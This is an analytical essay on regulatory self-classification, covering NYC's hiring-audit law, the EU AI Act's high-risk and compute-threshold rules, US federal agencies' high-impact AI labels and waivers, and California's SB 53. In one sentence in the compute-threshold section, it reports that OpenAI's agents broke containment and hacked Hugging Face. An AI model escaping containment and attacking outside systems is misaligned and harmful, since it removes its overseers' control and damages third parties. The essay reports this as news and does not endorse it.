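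The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. Suppose it passes 30% of men and 24% of women on to an interview. The women's impact ratio is 24 divided by 30, or 0.8. By a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so it would let an employer publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. But the published figure might help somebody bring a discrimination case under federal law.

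The city relies on job seekers to act on what they read, mainly by applying elsewhere. They can ask for a different selection process, but the employer must provide one only if another law requires it, for example because the applicant has a disability.

### How the final rules narrowed the law

The law covers software used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". In ordinary English, that could include any score a recruiter looks at before choosing whom to interview. The department's final rules, issued in April 2023, limit the phrase to three cases: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, such as a recruiter's judgment.

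The second of these tests has odd results. If an employer gives a tool's score 49% of the weight and an interview 51%, the law does not cover the tool, as long as the score never overrules the interviewers. Another employer that gives the score 20% and eight other criteria 10% each needs an audit, although the score matters much less. Wright and colleagues point out that two employers could use identical software and have different duties because of how they describe their own hiring.

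Many employers probably never assign percentage weights to their hiring criteria, so somebody has to work out afterwards which counted most. If a tool ranks 1,000 applications and a recruiter reads only the top 50, the employer could call the ranking a sorting aid, since the recruiter chooses whom to interview, or accept that the tool alone rejected the other 950 people.

Some commenters on the draft rules wanted the law to cover even less. The city's rulemaking record, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022), includes a request to remove "data analytics" and "statistical modelling" from the definition. Those terms stayed, but the limits on "substantially assist" probably matter more, because Wright and colleagues knew of no vendor whose tool fully replaced human judgment in hiring.

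### What 155 students could not find

About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%), so at least five employers with an audit report had no notice that the students could find. The researchers also concluded that the documents were of limited use to job seekers because they were hard to access and use.

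These numbers may or may not reflect widespread law-breaking. If all 391 employers used tools that the law covers, 373 of them failed to publish a required audit, but if only the 18 that published audits used such tools, every employer met that duty. A job seeker cannot tell from a company's website which is closer to the truth.

Wright and colleagues call this null compliance. A missing audit does not prove a breach, because an outsider does not know whether the law covers the employer. The term describes what the public knows, and each employer is still either complying or not.

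An employer may have no documents on its website for several reasons, some of which are legal and some of which breach the law. It may use no automated tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may have kept a finished audit private to reduce its legal risk. Some employers send notices to candidates by email or post, and others put the documents where few people would look.

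Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, but an employer with a bad result has a strong reason to decide that the law does not apply to it, or to risk the fine. The published audits could therefore make hiring tools as a whole look fairer than they are.

Local Law 144 created a new judgment, whether the law applies to a given tool, and the final rules left it to employers. This is not displacement in the strict sense, because the law did not take a hiring decision away from anyone. The law may also have led some employers to reduce a tool's official weight in 2023 to avoid an audit. There is no way to check, because nobody records how much weight employers give to software, whereas courts recorded the drug quantities that Tuttle studied.

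DLA Piper advises employers to list all their hiring software and work out with lawyers how they weigh each tool's output. This is sensible, but a lawyer's memo on the question is normally confidential, so the city would see only the outcome.

### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the auditors interviewed staff at three city agencies, read the enforcing department's procedures, tested the complaints system and repeated the department's checks on employers.

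The department relied mainly on complaints, and it received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an IT company's blog post. The auditors made 12 test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and only three reached the department. The helpline often sent callers to other agencies, and it told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Complaints might have been rare even with a perfect helpline, because applicants seldom know how much weight a score had.

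The department had also checked 32 companies and found one problem. The auditors checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of those who conducted them, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. All 32 had already published an audit, because the names came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. The department's check therefore included no employers that had decided the law did not apply to them.

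Wright and colleagues understood the law to give the department no power to start its own investigations. The Comptroller later concluded that the department has this power but rarely uses it.

The department agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and consult the city's technology office, whose help it had hardly used. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them, saying it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It also replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had received only two complaints and had not examined employers that disclosed nothing, so it would have little evidence either way.

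WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the department's budget and staff. The new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) said Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. A larger staff could start asking silent employers how they use their software. Under the 2023 definition, though, an employer could still answer that the interview counts for 51% of the decision and that the law therefore doesn't apply.

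### Article 6 of the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, makes the first decision about whether the system is high-risk. A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep detailed technical documentation and make sure that people can oversee it. Article 6 determines which systems count as high-risk.

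Some AI systems qualify as high-risk under the EU's AI Act because they are safety components of products, such as medical devices, that need an outside safety assessment. Others qualify because their purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes uses in education, credit, policing, migration, the courts and hiring, such as filtering job applications or evaluating candidates.

Under Article 6(3), a provider can treat a listed system as not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights and meets at least one of four conditions. The Act's preamble gives examples of each condition.

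| Condition in Article 6(3) | Example |
|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting incoming documents into categories |
| It improves the result of something a person has already done | Polishing the language of a finished draft |
| It detects departures from earlier decisions, and does not replace or influence a person's assessment without proper human review | Flagging marks that do not fit a teacher's usual pattern |
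| It prepares for an assessment that a person will make | Translating documents |

A system that profiles people cannot use these exemptions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work. A tool that scores job applicants almost certainly does this, so it would be high-risk even if the employer gave the score only 20% of the weight. For such tools, the profiling rule removes most of the discretion that New York leaves to employers.

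Some systems are harder to classify under the EU's filter. A program that copies each applicant's qualifications into a table is probably performing a narrow procedural task. If it adds a column for "years of relevant experience", it has to classify jobs as relevant or not, which may be profiling. The provider is the first to decide whether it is, and also writes the description of the system's purpose that everyone else starts from. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes in *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that providers are responsible for stating an intended purpose clearly and unambiguously.

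Before selling a system, a provider that uses Article 6(3) to exempt it from the high-risk requirements must write down its assessment and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the assessment. Most of the database is public, but entries on policing and migration go into a closed section. An authority that disagrees with the assessment can order the provider to meet the requirements, and it can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid them.

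### What changed in 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping the duty to register exempted systems. Parliament and the member states kept the duty but required less information. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, still describes registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But it deleted two items from the form: a short summary of the provider's reasons and a list of the countries where it offers the system.

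The public will therefore see what a system is for and which exemption its provider chose, but not why the provider thinks the exemption fits. An entry might describe a hiring tool as performing "a preparatory task" without explaining further. The provider still has to write the full assessment, so leaving out a short summary saves very little work. The deletion matters more to journalists, researchers and applicants, who have no right to request the full document, than to regulators, who do.

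The same regulation narrowed the category of safety components. AI that serves only for convenience, user assistance or efficiency no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. According to the preamble, the provider determines the intended purpose here too.

None of this has been tested in practice, because the EU also postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply in August 2026. They will now apply to systems on the Annex III list from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly, though public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. So a company that releases a hiring tool in November 2027 and later updates it will also have to decide whether the update was a significant change.

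The Commission's guidance on classification is also late. It was due by 2 February 2026 (Bollard, King and colleagues, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, 2026), but the Commission did not publish its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) until 19 May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them. In practice, much of the judgment about borderline systems may therefore move from providers to the officials who choose the guidelines' examples.

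### With and without a record

| | New York City | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who classifies the tool | Each employer | The provider, for all its customers |
| What the answer depends on | The weight an employer gives the output | The tool's purpose, its risk and whether it profiles people |
| Record of a decision that the rule does not apply | None required | A written assessment and a database entry |
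| Way to challenge that decision | No formal procedure | A national authority can overrule it |

When a provider exempts its own system from the high-risk rules, the EU makes national authorities the kind of forum that Bovens's definition of accountability requires. In New York, the department could in theory question an employer's decision about whether the law applies, but it has no list of the employers that made one.

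The EU's arrangement also makes checking easier, because one assessment covers a tool that hundreds of employers may use. But a mistake in that assessment affects applicants to all of them, as with the Dutch student grants software.

Null compliance could still occur in Europe at an earlier step, when a provider decides whether its product is on the Annex III list. The duty to document and register covers only listed systems, so a provider that thinks its product is not on the list has nothing to register. Suppose a company sells a scheduling assistant that also suggests which applicants to call first. If the company describes it as office software, the database will contain no entry, and an outsider will not know whether the company considered if the product was on the list. Authorities can investigate, but they would first have to notice the product.

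### Why let companies classify themselves?

Regulators commonly let companies decide whether a rule covers them, and Wright and colleagues accept that New York's law is not unusual in doing so. US federal agencies likewise classify their own uses of AI. An employer knows how its recruiters use a score, and an official could not learn this by inspecting the software. Officials are also scarce, and a department that missed most of the problems in 32 published audits could hardly examine hiring at every company in New York.

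The EU has the same difficulty. Its 2026 regulation cites the slow creation of national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, and it directs the Commission to give its AI Office enough permanent expert staff. If officials had to classify every system before its sale, a backlog would form, and reviewers under pressure to clear it would probably rely on the company's own description.

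Legislators can reduce the problem by choosing a trigger that outsiders can observe. New York could cover any software that scores or ranks applicants, whatever weight the employer gives it. Some employers would then have to pay for audits of tools that hardly affect anyone's chances. EU legislators made a similar trade-off in the AI Act when they barred exemptions for profiling systems and used training compute to identify the riskiest general-purpose models.

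A less demanding change would keep self-classification but have New York require large employers to tell the department which software they use to score candidates and, for each tool they consider exempt, what counts for more than its score in the hiring decision. Some employers would give misleading answers, but the department could compare the answers with what recruiters say in interviews. It would also know which of the 373 employers without a published audit to question first.

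## US federal agencies: reclassified AI uses and waivers

US federal agencies decide for themselves whether their AI needs safeguards, much as New York employers decide whether the hiring-audit law covers them. But most agencies have to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, so outsiders can sometimes see when an agency reclassifies a use.

The White House Office of Management and Budget set the rules in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum usually known by its number, M-25-21. The memorandum gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to put a set of safeguards on every "high-impact" use of AI or end that use.

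### What counts as high-impact

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect, for example, people's civil rights, health, or access to housing and jobs. If a model recommends denying someone a benefit and a clerk just passes the recommendation on, the use probably meets the test, but it may not if the clerk works through the file and gives the recommendation little weight. The memo does not define "principal", and a use can be high-impact under it with or without human oversight.

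Some AI uses count as high-impact unless the agency shows otherwise. The list, reproduced in AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), has 15 categories, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, detecting benefit fraud and federal hiring. To exempt a use, an official must explain in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why it does not meet the definition of high-impact. The chief AI officer can overrule the official at any time, but must also promote AI within the agency.

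For a high-impact use, the agency must test the AI before deploying it and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must also monitor the AI, train and oversee the staff who use it, and collect feedback. Where appropriate, people must be able to appeal to a human.

An agency has several ways to avoid some or all of this work without giving up the AI.

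| Reason the safeguards do not apply | Who decides | What the agency must record |
|---|---|---|
| The use is outside the 15 categories and does not meet the definition | The agency | The label in its inventory |
| The use is in a category but does not meet the definition | An agency official | A written explanation and a public summary |
| The use is a small, short pilot | The chief AI officer | A certification, tracked centrally |
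| The agency has a waiver | The chief AI officer | A written risk assessment, a report to the budget office within 30 days, a yearly renewal and a public summary |

The chief AI officer can waive a safeguard only if applying it would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations, and reclassifying the AI use takes less paperwork than a waiver.

### What agencies did at the deadline

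FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Energy reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses as "not high-impact" in April, which freed them from the safeguards. The two uses, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, were the Microsoft products Copilot for Microsoft 365 and Copilot Studio.

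Energy may have just corrected a mistake. Copilot for Microsoft 365 is a general office assistant, and an employee who asks it to shorten a memo is not deciding anything about anyone's rights. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* lets agencies report common uses, such as drafting documents and summarising reports, collectively unless a particular use is high-impact. Copilot Studio is harder to judge because people use it to build their own AI assistants, which could include one that screens job applicants. Energy did not answer FedScoop's request for comment.

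The timing is weak evidence of evasion, because a deadline gives an agency a reason to avoid the safeguards but also a reason to check its labels properly. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) removed the high-impact label from a records management system in the same month, and that could also be a correction.

Other agencies changed a use's status instead of its label. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the safeguard details for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, but retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment, where the requirements no longer applied. This may be the memo's intended effect, since an agency is supposed to stop using AI that lacks the safeguards.

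NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, though its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration listed no high-impact uses. The departments of Justice and Homeland Security had not posted updates, although Homeland Security uses an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people from photographs during law enforcement operations.

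### Counting the labels

Valerie Wirtschafter's *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (Brookings, 2026) compares the 2024 and 2025 inventories. High-impact uses rose from 351 to 445 but fell from 16.5% to 12.3% of all uses. The 2024 figures cover "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, the Biden administration's equivalent labels. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies put another 110 uses in a new category for AI that they presumed to be high-impact but decided was not.

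| | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact uses, 2025 | 445 | Brookings |
| Presumed high-impact, but the agency decided otherwise | 110 | FedScoop |
| Kept the label from 2024 to 2025 | 175 | Brookings |
| Lost the label from 2024 to 2025 | 32 | Brookings |
| Gained the label from 2024 to 2025 | 8 | Brookings |
| Lost the label around the April 2026 deadline | 3 | FedScoop |
| Waivers identified at the deadline | 1 | FedScoop |

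There are no extensions to count, because M-25-21 has no procedure for granting them. Some agencies were just late.

Among the uses that Wirtschafter could match across the two years, about 85% of those with the earlier label kept it, so agencies do not appear to have avoided the rules on a large scale. However, the matching misses any use that an agency renamed, and 32 uses lost the label, four times as many as gained it. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, including tools to triage threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, agencies gave the reason that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

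It is unclear how much of this comes from a change in the rules. Brookings describes the Biden-era test as whether AI would "control or significantly influence" outcomes, which sounds broader. But *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) points out that the Biden memo also used "principal basis" in its definition of rights-impacting AI.

Officials label similar uses differently, which is the best evidence that they have real discretion over the label. Within Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed the high-impact label from uses where the output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection kept the label but noted that the output was not the "sole basis". Two Justice Department offices gave different labels to what appears to be the same tool, PATTERN, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend and has helped determine who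 is eligible for early release.

The differences between departments are even larger. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tally of the government's own file, shows 215 high-impact uses out of 367 at Veterans Affairs and two out of 447 at Health and Human Services. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, which explains part of the gap. But it also seems to apply the label broadly, since Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) found a call-centre voice bot among its high-impact uses.

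Labeling a use high-impact does not guarantee the safeguards either. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about those safeguards. AI Analytics counted only 16 high-impact uses with an established way to appeal and another 78 with one in progress. Agencies marked appeals as not applicable for 34 uses and gave no answer for 317, though many of those were not yet in service and did not require an answer.

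### How a careful reviewer changes the category

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets policy for federal hiring, published its own interpretation of the principal-basis test. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026) reports that OPM's chief information officer wanted to help "overly cautious" agencies that treated all AI in hiring as high-impact. If he is right, some uses should never have been labeled high-impact, and removing the label corrects a mistake.

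The Office of Personnel Management's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) advises that AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. The official's review is then the justification for the decision. OPM applies this guidance to screening résumés and recommending whom to reject. It also covers scoring and ranking candidates, as long as an official can trace each score to the job's criteria and the applicant's answers.

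OPM calls the inquiry "functional, not formal" and does not accept review in name only. An agency must treat a use as high-impact if officials approve the AI's output without checking the applications, or if an official's written reason for a rejection merely restates the AI's.

Whether an AI tool is high-impact depends on how carefully officials read. Suppose two agencies buy the same résumé tool. In the first, officials read every application and write their own reasons. In the second, they read the AI's summaries and click "approve". The tool is high-impact only in the second agency. It could become high-impact in the first if officials became too busy to read every application, or stopped checking after a long run of accurate summaries.

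The agency has to choose a label before it deploys the tool, when it has only a plan for how officials will review the output. Officials may find that plan hard to follow. Reading 500 applications for ten minutes each takes about 83 hours, while reading 500 one-minute summaries takes about eight. An official who reads both saves no reading time, though he or she might notice something in a summary that he or she missed in the application. OPM wants agencies to use AI partly to help cut the average time to hire to 80 days, so officials will be under pressure to skip the full applications.

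If the agency decides that its officials will review carefully, it no longer has to meet M-25-21's requirements to monitor the AI and train the people who use it, two of the safeguards most likely to reveal careless review. OPM partly fills this gap by asking agencies to check accuracy on samples of cases. Its model form also commits the agency to revisit the label if audits show the review is not working.

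Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool can strongly affect an outcome without counting as high-impact. For example, an applicant could lose the job because a summary left out their best qualification, even if the official also skimmed the application.

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That test would leave agencies less room to choose, but it would also cover many minor tools, perhaps including one that tidies an official's notes.

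### Waivers

The only waiver FedScoop describes is for a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The chief AI officer of the Department of Energy, which the laboratory belongs to, waived the tool's independent review. But the department labels the tool "not high-impact", so it should not have needed a waiver.

Agencies may rarely need waivers if they can reclassify an AI use or call it a pilot. Langevin reports that the Department of Labor and a small agency that supervises offenders in Washington, D.C. did not expect to issue any waivers. Homeland Security and the General Services Administration had not disclosed whether they had any. A low count could therefore mean that agencies are meeting the requirements, that they are classifying AI uses so that the requirements don't apply, or that they have not reported their waivers.

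Homeland Security has since given its chief AI officer a broader power. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that this official can waive any requirement of a directive that took effect in September 2026, including its bans on certain uses, such as improper large-scale surveillance or tracking of individuals. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, objected that the directive requires no independent review of a waiver, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date.

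A waiver must be consistent with the law and government-wide policy, so it cannot make illegal surveillance legal. But it could remove limits the department had set for itself beyond what the law requires. A single official would decide, whereas M-25-21 at least requires that official to report a waiver of its safeguards to the budget office and renew it every year.

### Telling correction from avoidance

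Outsiders can see that the Department of Energy changed two labels but not why. Its *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* links to the current spreadsheet without listing changes or reasons. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026), however, lists a first release on 10 February and later files from 7 April and 4 May. The budget office's standard form has a field for whether a use is high-impact but none for why the answer changed.

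A useful record would give the old and new labels, the date, the person who decided and the reason. It would also say what staff did with the tool before and after the change, and which safeguards were unfinished at the time. If Oak Ridge's staff only used Copilot to draft emails, and the laboratory had already completed most of the safeguards, the change was probably a correction. If a tool still ranked people for investigation after the change, and nobody had started its impact assessment by late March, the change was more likely a way to avoid the safeguards.

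Hiring tools need a further check because their label depends on how well officials review their output. Officials may rarely disagree with the AI because the tool is good or because they are lazy reviewers. A better test than counting disagreements would have other officials decide a sample of the same applications without seeing the AI's output. If the officials who saw the output repeated its mistakes much more often than those who did not, the output was probably driving their decisions.

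Auditors would also need the AI's original text to tell whether an official had merely restated it, and agencies may not always keep that text. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* says that material an agency relies on in a decision may be a federal record (discussed in Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*). But agencies can destroy some "intermediary" records as soon as they have created the next record. If an AI-written reason for rejecting an applicant is one of those records, the agency could delete it once the official has signed the final version.

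## Training-compute thresholds: what gets counted

US agencies label an AI use high-impact according to how much a decision depends on it, and officials can disagree about that. Lawmakers who wanted to regulate the most powerful AI models looked for a trigger that requires less judgment. Many chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 sets one of 10^26.

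### Why lawmakers chose compute

Models that take more compute to train are usually more capable, and so could do more harm. Nobody can list everything a general-purpose model can do, or test a model that does not exist yet, but measuring compute requires neither. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that a provider can estimate fairly easily. A company also has to reserve its computers before training starts, so it can tell in advance whether it will cross a threshold. The Commission accepts that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

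Under the review clause in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, California officials should aim for trigger definitions that are simple, that a company can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on the first two criteria but badly on the third, because companies often keep the underlying figures secret.

### What each threshold triggers

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
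|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Legal effect | The Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" | The model is a "frontier model" |
| Main duties | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, keep it secure | Publish a report on the model; companies with revenue above $500 million also publish a safety framework |
| Can the company argue that its model is an exception? | Yes | No |
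| Can officials add a model below the threshold? | Yes | No |
| Status | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 |

The EU duties are separate from those for high-risk uses such as hiring. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models released before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

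The EU also uses a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, to help decide which models are general-purpose. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, shows that the Commission first proposed 10^22. It raised the figure tenfold because several of the smaller models it had used as examples came from academic groups and non-profits, which it judged the rules should not cover.

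SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. According to a California Assembly analysis, large developers must describe whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but the law sets no standard for how well they manage them. Some duties also have their own thresholds. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that when OpenAI's agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting.

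### Estimating the number

For many language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

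For a model with 300 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, the estimate is 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is well over the EU's threshold but only about a third of California's.

Many large models use only some of their parameters, the "active" ones, for each token. If this model had 1.5 trillion total parameters, an outsider who did not know how many were active might put the total into the formula and get 1.8 × 10^26, which is over both thresholds. The Commission offers the formula only for some "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token.

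A smaller model can also take more compute to train than a larger one. In the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters exceeds 10^23 operations while one with 3.8 billion falls below that, because the smaller model was trained on about 11 times as many tokens.

Providers can instead multiply the number of chips by how long they ran, their top speed, and the share of that speed they reached on average. The last figure may be a guess. The Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples. If the true share were 35%, the compute total would be 30% lower.

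The Commission accepts any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. So a company could honestly report 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold, when it had used 1.17 × 10^25. A company that wanted to stay under the threshold could choose assumptions that lowered its estimate, much as some American prosecutors brought drug quantities up to a legal threshold. But the margin matters only for models close to the threshold, and providers have to document their assumptions.

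### What goes into the total

Companies do much more than a single training run to make a model capable. The Commission's general rule is that a provider should count all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but there are several exceptions.

| Compute used for | Does it count in the EU? |
|---|---|
| The main training run and the provider's later fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including examples the provider throws away | Yes |
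| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the provider merges into the new one | Yes |
| Training a larger "parent" model for distillation | No |
| Training a separate model that scores the new one's answers | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data | No |
| Safety tests that do not improve the model | No |

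Synthetic data are training examples that a model has generated. Suppose a company uses 7 × 10^24 operations on its main run, 1 × 10^24 on fine-tuning and 4 × 10^24 on generating synthetic data. It keeps the best tenth of the synthetic data. The total is 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the EU's threshold. If the company left out the operations used to generate the examples it rejected, the total would be 8.4 × 10^24, which is under. The company could also get under the threshold by making all the synthetic data public. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because a provider may be unable to tell them from other public data, but publishing the data does not make the model less capable.

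In distillation, a model learns from the outputs of a parent model, which is usually larger. A company could spend 10^26 operations on the parent and 5 × 10^24 on the smaller model. The smaller model would fall below the EU's threshold even if it had learned most of what the parent could do. The company has separate duties for the parent if it puts that model on the EU market.

The treatment of discarded training runs is less clear. The Commission excludes work that helps only through the lessons people learn from it, so a provider that abandons a run and starts afresh can probably leave out the first attempt. If the provider reuses the parameters from that attempt, it has to count the compute used to train them.

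SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material changes, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. The definition does not mention synthetic data or distillation, so for now developers and their lawyers must decide whether to include them.

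### Who is responsible for a modified model

The Commission normally treats a company that modifies another's model as the provider of the new version only if the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original. For the model that took 3.6 × 10^25 operations, the cutoff is 1.2 × 10^25. A company could modify that model using 1.1 × 10^25 operations, enough to trigger the presumption for a new model, without becoming responsible for the result.

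The Commission made the limit relative because training on the same extra data takes more compute on a larger model. It expects few modifications to reach the limit at present. If the second company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Whether a company that used 5 × 10^24 operations is responsible could therefore depend on what the original developer had told it.

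California has a stricter test for becoming a frontier developer. The definition, as quoted in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, is based on the compute that a developer itself "has used, or intends to use". Someone who lightly fine-tunes another company's huge model therefore does not seem to qualify. A company that starts a run large enough to cross the threshold does seem to, even if it later abandons the run.

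### Contesting the EU's presumption

A provider whose model exceeds the EU's threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced and so poses no systemic risk. The provider must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast test results, and meet its duties while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept added safeguards as grounds for an exemption, since a capable model still poses risks that somebody has to manage.

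The Commission compares the model with others available at the time, so it could reach different decisions on two identical models if their providers applied a year apart. In these cases, crossing the threshold mainly determines who has to make the argument, and officials still have to judge how capable the model is.

### Powerful models below the threshold

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. According to a clarification cited in backslashN's *Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that figure includes reinforcement learning and other work after the main training run. The models would therefore stay below California's threshold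 even with those stages counted, as SB 53 requires.

Vladimir Nesov, commenting in the same discussion, pointed out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more. If one did, Anthropic is a frontier developer and must publish a safety framework. But SB 53 requires a separate report only for each new frontier model, so Anthropic would not have to produce one for a Claude model below 10^26 operations, however capable it was. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and may well cover the same model.

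Compute is expensive, so Anthropic had good reason to use less of it whatever the law required. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Suppose that reaching a given level of capability takes half as much compute each year. A model that needed 3 × 10^26 operations in 2025 would need 1.5 × 10^26 in 2026 and 7.5 × 10^25 in 2027, which is below California's threshold. The model would be just as dangerous, and nobody would have misreported anything. This failure differs from displacement because nobody had to use discretion to get around the rule.

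A fixed threshold can also become too low. If companies start using 10^25 operations to train ordinary models, the EU will presume systemic risk where there is little, and its officials will have more rebuttals to judge.

Kaplan also noted that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. A regulator relying on them might have wrongly placed some models above California's threshold, which is a serious problem because outsiders are supposed to be able to verify whether a model crosses it.

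Both laws allow for updates. The Commission can change the EU's threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to enact. The department's first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, identifies which companies the law should cover as one of the choices the state faces.

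### Other possible triggers

Capability tests would measure something much closer to what lawmakers worry about than training compute is. But somebody has to choose the tests, replace them as models improve, decide how much effort to put into drawing out a model's abilities, and set the score that counts as dangerous. A company can forecast a model's results before training it, but the forecast depends on the company's own assumptions.

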